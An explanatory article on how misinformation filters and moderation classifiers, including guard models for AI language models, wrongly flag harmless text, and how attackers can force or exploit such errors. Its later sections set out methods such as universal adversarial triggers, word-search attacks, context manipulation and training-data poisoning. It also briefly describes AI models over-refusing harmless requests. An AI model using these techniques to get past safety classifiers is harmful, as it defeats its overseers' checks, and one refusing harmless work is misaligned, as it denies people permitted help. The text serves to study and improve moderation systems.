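# False positives and manipulation in misinformation filters and content-moderation classifiers

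## How a text classifier reaches a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, usually by computing a numerical score. Spam filters are the most familiar example. Social networks run classifiers over posts and comments to find hate speech, threats, sexual content or false claims. Companies that offer AI language models use classifiers called guard models to check users' requests and the models' answers. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine-learned classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

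Text classifiers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a violating or false text that the classifier misses. A false positive is a harmless or true text that it flags, and the author can lose an audience, an account or income as a result. Many false positives happen by accident because of the words a text uses. Others happen because someone has manipulated the wording, the surrounding comments or the training data to cause them, using the same process that produces the accidental ones.

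### One post on its way through

Suppose someone writes "Masks are not dangerous" on a platform with a misinformation filter, that is, a classifier whose flagged category is false or misleading content. The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which here are simply the four words (larger models also cut rare words into fragments). Each token then becomes a number or a list of numbers. In logistic regression, a simple and very common method, the number is a weight. Training on labelled examples gives positive weights to words that point towards the flagged category and negative weights to words that point away from it. The program adds up the weights and a constant called the bias, and puts the total z through the sigmoid function,

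σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can stand for a probability.

A classifier can flag a true post along with the false one it contradicts. In an invented example, "masks" has a weight of 0.9, "are" 0, "not" −0.2 and "dangerous" 1.6, and the bias is −1.2. The post "Masks are not dangerous" totals 1.1, which gives a score of 0.75. The false post "Masks are dangerous" totals 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79. The system acts on any text whose score exceeds its threshold. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set the threshold at 0.5 in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, so the system would flag both posts.

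Once a post has a score, the platform needs a rule for acting on it. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A common design has two thresholds, with automatic decisions at both ends of the scale and human review in the middle. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses such a system and finds that, past a certain point, extra human review adds very little accuracy. Other systems have no fixed threshold. In the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), moderators review as many of the highest-scoring tweets as their hours allow, so the effective threshold depends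 on staffing. On average across languages, 38 per cent of the tweets in the top half per cent by score were offensive but not hateful.

Outsiders usually struggle to tell whether a program or a person applied a given label. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels as a data stream, is a partial exception. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) treats labels that arrive in bulk within seconds as probably automatic and those that take hours or days as a sign of substantial human involvement. Meta is shifting further towards automation. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, it promises "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems outperform the old ones in tests, while people will still handle matters such as the final appeal over a disabled account.

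### Counting the errors

Bluesky's openness also makes it possible to count mistakes. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the network, some with images, and judged each one by hand against the platform's rules. They then gave the written policy to several AI models and compared the verdicts. The rates they published for Google's Gemini 3.5 work out to roughly these counts:

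| | Violates the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 15 (false positives) |
| Passed | 9 (false negatives) | 958 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 973, or about 1.5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact violating, here 18 out of 33, or 55 per cent. Both figures reflect the same 15 mistakes, but they differ widely because violating posts are rare, so publishing only one of them can make the model look excellent or poor. Recall, the share of violating texts that the classifier catches, is 18 out of 27. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.60.

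Accuracy is close to useless when one class is rare. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows this with a classifier that labels everything negative. In the Bluesky sample, a filter that passed every post would be right 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for Gemini.

Bluesky's own system had the opposite trade-off, with perfect precision on the random posts but a recall of only 0.12. In a second sample, of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, however, the annotators judged about one in six harmless. The researchers had balanced this sample across nine kinds of label, so the figure is not the platform's overall error rate.

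### Four kinds of classifier

Keyword rules are the oldest kind of text classifier and still common. The chat service Discord, for example, lets community owners list words for its AutoMod tool to catch. Such a rule takes little computing power, and anyone can see why it fired. But it checks only whether the words appear, not how the sentence uses them, so a rule against "masks are dangerous" also catches a nurse who quotes the phrase to correct it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that slight alterations also get past keyword rules. Reddit is moving away from this method. Its new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule (Android Authority, August 2026). Together with two companion tools, Rules Hub will eventually take over enforcement from the older, pattern-matching Automod (The Next Web, 2026).

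The mask example above used a linear model over word counts. Unlike a keyword list, it weighs many words at once, and its weights can be inspected. But it ignores word order. A set of lecture slides from UMass Amherst gives the sentence "i hate the actor i love the movie", in which swapping "hate" and "love" changes the meaning but not the counts. The model also can't easily make the effect of one word depend on another. Giving "not" a large negative weight could stop it from flagging "Masks are not dangerous", but would also let "Vaccines are not safe" through. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual fix, which is to attach a marker to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "dangerous" and "not-dangerous" get separate weights. This works for the mask post but not for "It is a myth that masks are dangerous", which contains no negation word.

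Fine-tuned transformers can distinguish a claim from a statement that the claim is a myth. A transformer is a neural network that turns each token into a long list of numbers, then adjusts each list layer by layer based on the other tokens, so "dangerous" ends up with different numbers after "it is a myth that". Engineers take a network already trained on a lot of general text (BERT is the standard example) and train it further on labelled posts. Palla and colleagues credit these models with better detection of sarcasm and coded language.

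A traditional text classifier is not given the written policy it enforces, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. It learns the policy indirectly, from whatever distinguishes the training examples labelled unsafe from the others. Sometimes it learns a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the label in the training data but does not make a text false or harmful. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) identifies four likely shortcuts in misinformation data: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

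Language models that are given a written policy avoid this gap. The prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the post, and the model returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way. Many other guard models have definitions of unsafe content that are fixed in advance, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls Llama Guard and similar models "prebaked" for this reason. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard reached an F1 of only 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and it still scored lower when given the full policy.

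A policy in the prompt can state exceptions, which matter a great deal for false positives. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models only the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Giving them detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the flagging. It is less clear how much of a long policy the models use. When asked to cite the rules behind its verdicts, Google's Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules, though some of those may not have applied to any post in the sample.

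The method's weakness is its sensitivity to wording. Palla and colleagues collect experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalisation, altered a model's performance, and *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes to a policy's phrasing can change the decision on the same post. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. In some areas it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes what they flag to the larger model, so harmless text flagged by a small classifier gets a second check.

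### What a misinformation filter measures

None of these methods establishes by itself whether masks are dangerous. Facebook acknowledged this in *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), which explained that the company's classifier predicted how likely a fact-checker would be to rate a post false. That prediction determined whether the post was sent for fact-checking.

Fact-checkers' verdicts also supply the training data. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2022) followed the construction of one classifier in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*. Its dataset held about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, and 95 per cent of the claims were labelled as misinformation. Verdicts can change after the claims are labelled. During the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, Facebook automatically labelled an article critical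 of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then withdrew the label after the outlet complained.

Resemblance to a claim that fact-checkers have already rejected is probably the most reliable signal, but it is still fragile. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes software that should recognise "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe" as the same claim, but also distinguish posts that differ by a word or two and mean opposite things. Meta's 2022 account shows an image whose false headline becomes accurate after two small changes of wording, a difference that is obvious to people but hard for software to detect. According to *How fact-checking works*, Meta therefore generally puts notices only on identical or nearly identical copies. Outsiders cannot edit the list of rejected claims, but quoting a claim to rebut it makes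 a post resemble that claim more closely.

Writing style is a weaker signal, and the writer controls it entirely. Early detectors looked for emotional or subjective language, on the theory that fake news is written to be lively. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation* (2023) observes that classifiers of this type do worse on subjects missing from their training data.

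A source's record is harder to tamper with because it takes time to build or damage. Facebook's filter considered whether a Page had spread false news before. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) reviews research systems that use a speaker's past accuracy, or a news outlet's reliability as predicted from its articles and Wikipedia description. A wrong rating of one post may also count against the source's next post.

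Readers' reactions are the easiest signal for an outsider to influence. The filter Facebook described in 2018 used reports from users and comments whose phrasing suggested disbelief. Facebook knew that people report posts they merely dislike, and reports alone did not start a fact-check. Meta still uses both signals in many countries outside the United States, and it may show a suspected post to fewer people before a fact-checker reviews it. A crowd of sceptical comments could therefore reduce a true post's audience during the hours when most people would have read it. In the United States, Meta has replaced its fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, and it is testing the same change in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) that Meta's Oversight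 Board has asked it to keep the fact-checkers.

A system comes closest to checking whether a claim is true when it retrieves evidence. The system in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) searches the web before it judges a claim, which improved its performance substantially. Its verdict then depends on the pages the search returns, so anyone who can get a page into the results has some influence over the verdict.

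### Who would force a flag, and how

Most research on attacks concerns evasion, in which the attacker wants a violating text to pass. The usual tool is an adversarial example, which *ERINIA* (Przybyła and Saggion, 2023) defines as an input with small modifications that keep its meaning but change the classifier's prediction. In a false-positive attack, the attacker instead wants the classifier to flag something harmless. Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the decision as the attacker wanted.

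How hard it is to manipulate a classifier depends on the attacker's access to it. A white-box attacker has the classifier's internal parameters and can calculate which words raise the score. For a linear model, reading the list of weights is enough. Anyone can get this kind of access to a guard model that is publicly downloadable. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the result, which may be a score but is more often just a label or a missing post. Trying replacements at random is impractical because there are too many combinations. Przybyła and Saggion put the number of ways to replace k words in a text of N words, from a dictionary of V words, at (V × N)^k. For two replacements in a twenty-word post and a dictionary of 10,000 words, that is 40 billion. Attackers therefore use rules of thumb to choose which words to try, or train a second model to search for them.

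Someone who wants another person's post flagged usually cannot edit it, but can try to manipulate the context the classifier sees or its training data. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts alongside the content under review. Context can also include comments and retrieved pages. An attack on the training data, known as data poisoning, plants examples that teach the classifier to flag the wrong thing. It takes more patience, but it can affect every post that shares the planted feature.

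A business or political campaign may try to get a competitor's posts wrongly flagged so that fewer people see them. The flags can also harm the competitor's account, since Meta restricts accounts that repeatedly share content rated false and can stop them from earning money. A government that wants to suppress an accurate report can use a platform's filter instead of issuing an order that someone could challenge in court. Someone who objects to the filter itself can use screenshots of just a few absurd flags on plainly true posts to argue that the platform should switch it off.

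## Ordinary words that set off a filter

On 26 June 2020, Twitter users discovered that tweets containing the words "oxygen" and "frequency" drew a warning label. The label, which appeared even under jokes, read "Get the facts about COVID-19" and led to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus". According to Gizmodo (2020), Twitter had started a few weeks earlier to label tweets that blamed the disease on 5G, the new mobile network standard. Such theories had already led people in Britain to burn mobile masts.

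Vice reported that the episode began before 5 a.m. and ended at about noon. During those hours, users tried to trigger the label for fun. The commentator Tim Pool tweeted that he had gone scuba diving and used too much oxygen because of the frequency of his breathing, then invited others to try. Kelsey Atherton, a writer on defence technology, got the label for a tweet that criticised moderation by algorithm and happened to contain both "5G" and "oxygen". When the mass labelling stopped, the filter also stopped labelling tweets that did look like conspiracy theories. Leskin (2020) reported in *Twitter has apologized for slapping a COVID-19 label on tweets about 5G* that the labels already attached were still up on Monday afternoon.

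Twitter's support account apologised for the labels on unrelated tweets and said in the same thread that the company was building "new automated capabilities" to apply them (Digital Trends, *Twitter will refine fact-checking labels on tweets linking COVID-19 to 5G*, 2020). A spokesperson told Vice that Twitter preferred to label too much rather than too little, to reduce harm. But Wasim Ahmed, a social media researcher, told Leskin that false labels could draw attention to the conspiracy theory, and that its believers might even take them as evidence that something suspicious was going on.

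Twitter probably flagged these words because, in one version of the theory, 5G is a dangerous frequency that "sucks the oxygen out of the atmosphere". Lange made this connection in *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'*, but Twitter did not confirm it or say whether an employee had written a keyword rule or a model had learned the association from examples. The exact trigger is also uncertain, since Vice described it as "5G" plus "oxygen".

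### How two harmless words add up

A learned model could easily produce this behaviour. As an illustration, with invented weights, suppose that "oxygen" and "frequency" each have a weight of 3, all other words have 0, and the bias is −4. Then

score = σ(−4 + 3a + 3b),

where a is 1 if the tweet contains "oxygen" and 0 if not, and b does the same for "frequency". A tweet with neither word scores 0.02. With one of them it scores 0.27, and with both 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, a diver can mention oxygen and a radio amateur can mention frequency, but Pool's scuba tweet gets the label.

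A hand-written rule that flags any tweet with both words would give the same results. An outsider would have to vary the rest of the tweet to distinguish such a rule from a learned model. If the model had also learned a weight of −3 for "scuba", adding that word would lower the score to 0.27, whereas a keyword rule would still flag the tweet. Press reports that the label appeared on any tweet with the right words are therefore evidence of a rule, but only weak evidence, because people share only the tweets that get a silly label.

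During training, a logistic regression program scores each example, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weight of each word in the text:

new weight = old weight + η × (label − score) × count.

Here the label is 1 for misinformation and 0 for harmless text, the count is how often the word occurs, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose engineers gather training tweets by searching for 5G and the coronavirus. Most of these tweets that mention oxygen will repeat the conspiracy theory, so each one pushes the weight of "oxygen" up. Tweets by divers and nurses would push it down again, but the search didn't collect them. Relying on the word makes the model more accurate on its training data and on any test data gathered in the same way, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem.

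### Words for groups of people

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the classic study of such a shortcut. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. They trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

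The cause was easy to find in the data. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About 9.6 per cent of the comments in the test sample were toxic, and if the same was true of the training data, then Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

So a comment containing the word was more likely toxic than not, and a model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would usually be right. "Black" appeared in 0.7 per cent of toxic comments and 0.6 per cent of all comments. By the same calculation, 11 per cent of comments containing it were toxic, barely above the average for all comments.

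To test whether this imbalance caused the errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the words with the most lopsided records. A control model got the same number of passages picked at random. They then ran all the models on made-up sentences such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything", filled in with different group words, and added up how far the false positive rate for each word lay from the overall rate:

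Σ |FPR − FPR(word)|.

The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the balanced model, which was 29 per cent lower than the original. The drop came from the choice of passages, since extra text alone did not lower the total. On ordinary comments, the balanced model ranked toxic ones above harmless ones almost exactly as well as the original did. It still treated the group words unevenly, so either too few passages were added or the mix of examples was only part of the problem.

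A year later, Google researchers were still using the same error as their standard example. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues wrote that toxicity classifiers called "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Changing only one word in a sentence has since become a common way to test for this shortcut.

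Models can also learn shortcuts other than words for groups. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), one author wrote 70 per cent of the sexist examples in a widely used collection of hateful tweets, and one wrote 90 per cent of the racist examples. A model trained on that collection could do well by learning to recognise how a few people write.

### Dialect and the people who label it

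To balance the data, someone has to decide which examples are harmless, and people get this wrong too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two popular collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They used software to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them) or in what they called white-aligned English. In both collections, tweets in African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

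Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had not called offensive, against 9.0 per cent for white-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged 26.0 per cent of African American English tweets as abusive, against 4.5 per cent for white-aligned English. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3 per cent against 87.5). Annotators had presumably labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive, so the classifier could match most of their labels by answering "offensive".

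The figure of 46.3 per cent may well be too low, because it counts only tweets that annotators had cleared. If annotators mistook a friendly tweet for an insult and the classifier made the same mistake, the calculation counted this as a correct detection.

Sap and colleagues also tested how far the labels depended on what annotators knew. They had different groups of crowdworkers rate the same 1,351 tweets on a scale where 0 means the tweet could not offend anyone and 1 means it could. The average rating was 0.55 for workers who saw only the text and 0.44 for workers who were also told the likely dialect, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. Three quarters of the workers were white, and a different group might have had a different baseline.

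Perspective had the same weakness at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, 95 per cent. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so one team's careless annotation can't explain it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

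### Chess

A classifier trained on correct labels can still make mistakes when it is applied to a community that uses the same words differently. On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked the chess channel of Antonio Radić, known as Agadmator, for "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that his references to black against white in chess had triggered the block.

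In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested whether classifiers mistake talk about chess for hate speech. They ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One, trained on tweets, flagged 1.25 per cent of the comments. The other, trained on posts from a white supremacist forum, flagged 0.43 per cent. They then read 1,000 of the flagged comments and judged 82.4 per cent harmless and 11.9 per cent hateful, but could not decide about the rest. One of the harmless comments said that White's attack on Black was brutal and that White was stomping all over Black's defences.

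Real violations were rare, as in the Bluesky sample, so even a low false positive rate made a large share of the flags wrong. The Twitter-trained classifier flagged only around 1 per cent of the harmless comments, but that came to roughly 7,400. Neither classifier was YouTube's own, so the study makes Radić's theory plausible without confirming it. The researchers inferred from reading the comments that "black", "white" and "attack" were responsible, but did not remove these words to see whether the scores fell.

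### Negation and quotation

The chess comments use words in an innocent sense. Sentences that use hostile words in their usual sense but reject the hostile claim are harder to classify. On 24 February 2017, shortly after Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues negated nine rude sentences from its website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). The originals scored between 79 and 91 per cent for toxicity, and the negated versions still scored between 65 and 84 per cent.

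When the researchers inserted "not" into "It's stupid and wrong", for example, its Perspective score fell from 89 to 83 per cent. Perspective was not a simple linear model, but applying the inverse sigmoid function to those scores gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The total z falls from about 2.1 to 1.6, and it would have to drop below zero for the score to fall under 50 per cent. Inserting "not" therefore lowered z by about a quarter of the necessary amount.

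Nine sentences are a small sample, and some of the negations are odd, such as "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated", which is still not a compliment. But later, larger tests suggest the same thing. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 3,728 short test sentences for hate speech classifiers, based on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that people who quote a hateful remark to call it out "will get picked up by the system". Of the 29 types of test, 11 consist of harmless sentences, each a close variant of a hateful sentence in the set. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence, and the researchers removed every sentence whose label more than one annotator disagreed with.

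They tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 50 per cent, and two versions of the BERT network that differed only in their training data. That data came from the two tweet collections Sap and colleagues had examined. The table gives the share of harmless sentences each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Harmless sentence | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective |
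|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two Muslims") | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Praise of a group ("I love immigrants") | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Hateful remark quoted to condemn it | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The bottom row shows that all three could tell a swear word from an attack, so they were doing more than matching a list of bad words. The results in the top row seem to reflect the shortcut that Dixon and colleagues found. The shortcut is far weaker in Perspective and varies by a factor of two between the BERT versions, which is good evidence that training data matters. All three failed almost completely on negated hate. Röttger and colleagues note that their tests can't show whether a failure comes from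 a gap in the training data or a limit of the model's design.

The researchers built these sentences to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often the classifiers went wrong on real posts. The results on harmless sentences can also be misleading on their own. A fourth system, the commercial product SiftNinja, let through 96 per cent of the negated hate but caught only 9 per cent of the actual hate in the set.

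Perspective apparently still has this problem. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) reports that Perspective gives high scores to insults with "not" in front of them. The paper proposes finding the negated phrase with a grammar tool, scoring it separately, and replacing its score s with 1 − s. In its worked example, the fragment "not an idiot" scores 0.93, which becomes 0.07. Reversing every negated phrase's score would make "not changing", which scores 0.03, look extremely toxic, so the method reverses only scores above 0.5. The method is neat, but it needs an exception in its own first example, which suggests it will struggle with the variety of ways people disagree with things.

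### Judging a claim by its wording

With insults, the classifiers gave "not" too little weight. In fact-checking data, the same word can become a reason to call a claim false.

FEVER is a large dataset for training systems to check claims against evidence from Wikipedia. The system must classify each passage as supporting a claim, refuting it, or not containing enough information. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a BERT classifier on the claims without the evidence. It was right 61.7 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right 33.3 per cent of the time. A leading system that used the evidence was only about 8 points more accurate than the classifier.

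Some of this could reflect knowledge of the world, since BERT's general training included Wikipedia. The researchers therefore trained another claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3 per cent with the learned representations and 54.1 per cent with the random ones, so knowledge of the world contributed little.

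Most of the advantage seems to have come from the phrasing. The researchers ranked two-word phrases by a measure called local mutual information,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

where w is the phrase and l the label. The first factor favours phrases that are common, and the second favours phrases that make the label likelier than usual. At the top of the list for refuted claims was "did not". Of the training claims that contained it, 83 per cent had the label "refutes". "Failed to", "yet to" and "unable to" were even more one-sided. The people who wrote false claims for the dataset had often simply taken a true one and negated it.

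A classifier that looks only at a sentence's wording can label a true statement false. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title. The claim was true until she won one in July 2019. Its wording stayed the same, so the classifier must give it the same verdict before and after her win.

To test whether systems that receive the evidence use it, the researchers wrote new claims and passages, pairing each claim once with a passage that supported it and once with a passage that refuted it. The wording of a claim therefore gave no clue to the answer, and a system that ignored the evidence would score 50 per cent. Three evidence-reading systems that had scored between 80.8 and 86.2 per cent on the ordinary FEVER pairs scored between 55.9 and 58.7 per cent on the new ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because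 the new passages state things that are untrue, such as that Aristotle never visited Athens. But results so close to 50 per cent suggest that the systems had made little use of the evidence.

Real rumours may have less obvious patterns of wording than FEVER's artificial claims, but classifiers can still rely on those patterns. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compared training on claims alone with training on claims paired with a second text. On FEVER, the second text raised accuracy from 61.5 to 88.9 per cent. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of naturally occurring claims, the classifier did better without it. This is unsurprising, because the second text in those collections is not proper evidence, but it means that a classifier's success on them can come entirely from the claims' wording and subject matter.

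Corrections are full of negations, so a misinformation filter may mistake them for false claims. A health agency that writes "vaccines do not cause autism" uses both the subject of a false claim and the kind of phrase used to make claims false in FEVER. None of these studies measured how often this leads to a wrong flag on a real platform.

### Commercial services since 2024

Most of the classifiers described so far are more than five years old. In the largest recent test of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five of them between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The false positive rates were as follows.

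| Service | Civil Comments | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 16.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 39.1% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

The comments in Civil Comments are fairly long, averaging 48 words. HateXplain contains short posts, and all five services did badly on it. A low false-positive rate can also result from a filter flagging very little. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written sentences with veiled prejudice, but it missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones. It was still quite good at scoring the hateful texts above the harmless ones, which suggests that the threshold was badly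 placed for this material.

To find which words were responsible, the researchers hid words from the services and measured how the score changed, a technique based on Shapley values from game theory. "Gay", "muslim", "christians" and "chinese" were four of the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were words for groups of people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences.

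The team also repeated the one-word swap on thousands of sentences. Replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. But words for Latin American people often got lower scores than "white" did, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. So the shortcut that Jigsaw's researchers explained in 2018 was still present in commercial products six years later, though much weaker in some.

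Two of the researchers read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 27 per cent of Microsoft's errors and 20 per cent of Amazon's, but only 6 per cent of Perspective's, which fits Perspective's relatively good HateCheck result on neutral mentions. Negation accounted for 5 per cent of Perspective's errors and at most 2 per cent of any other service's. These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates, and they depend on how many negated sentences the datasets contain. Measuring how much the services have improved on negation would require rerunning the HateCheck sentences.

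The two readers thought that 13 per cent of Perspective's false positives and 10 per cent of OpenAI's were hateful after all, and they were unsure about roughly another tenth, so the true false positive rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. The datasets also have the same skew that caused the original problem. In HateXplain, 85 per cent of the sentences that contained a neutral word for one of the groups were labelled "hate speech", so a company that trains on such data today will teach its model the same association.

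Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, but Jigsaw has announced its closure, which is the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Language models, its obvious successors, depend less on single words, but they still have trouble with words whose meaning depends on the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested specialised moderation models and general-purpose ones on reclaimed slurs and found low agreement with human judgments, although the human annotators also struggled to agree with one another. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some verdicts and made others worse. Often the model restated the definition without addressing who was speaking to whom.

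Language models can also wrongly flag pleasant text. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) instructed models to flag a text only if offensive, violent, sexual or similar expressions were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant in it. One or more of the models still flagged inoffensive texts with positive wording or wording about events. They also blocked some requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. This mistake is closely related to over-refusal, in which an AI assistant turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The paper gives the example of an advertiser that uses such a model to avoid unsafe pages and would miss the chance to appear beside harmless ones.

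## Short added text that makes a safe message look unsafe

The Twitter users who played with "oxygen" and "frequency" had found a fixed piece of text that gets almost any message flagged, which an attacker could use on purpose. In the invented model above, adding both words raises every tweet's total by 6, because a linear model adds up the weights. In general, adding a phrase with a combined weight of c puts a message over a threshold of 0.5 if its original total was above −c.

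A neural network offers no such guarantee, because the effect of a phrase depends on the words around it. The attacker has to search for a phrase that works in most surroundings. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave a method for doing this. They looked for the trigger a that minimises

average over x of −log p(target label | a + x),

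where x runs over a set of example texts and a + x is the text with the trigger in front of it. The quantity −log p is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability, so a low average means that the trigger works on most of the examples. The search starts from a repeated filler word and keeps swapping in words that should lower the average.

Researchers cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent by adding three words. They had banned words that express an opinion, so the added words were not simply insults. One added word lowered accuracy to 46 per cent, and ten lowered it to 13 per cent.

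The effect was even stronger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers put one negative pronoun in front of the second sentence, a classifier labelled 99.43 per cent of the implied sentences as contradictions. This result alone is not conclusive, because a negative word might really change the sentence's meaning, but a sports-related noun, which negates nothing, worked about as well.

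The dataset explains most of this. The pronoun was the word most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label, as measured by log(p(l | w) / p(l)). This measure is also the second factor in the formula that Schuster and colleagues used to find "did not" in FEVER. Wallace and colleagues then tried the top-ranked words without running any search, and these cut one classifier's accuracy on implied sentences to below 4 per cent. So a universal trigger can work by exploiting a shortcut that the classifier learned from its training data. This also explains why triggers carry over to other classifiers. The researchers found the SNLI words using two models, and a third model trained on the same data lost even more accuracy.

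A fixed trigger phrase can't exploit every shortcut a classifier uses. The triggers mostly failed to make classifiers label one sentence as implying another. This is probably because the classifiers judged implication partly by how many words the two sentences shared, and no single phrase can add shared words to every pair.

These early triggers were often gibberish, so a person could spot them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked natural to readers and still caused classifiers to mislabel text.

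### Blocking requests to an AI model

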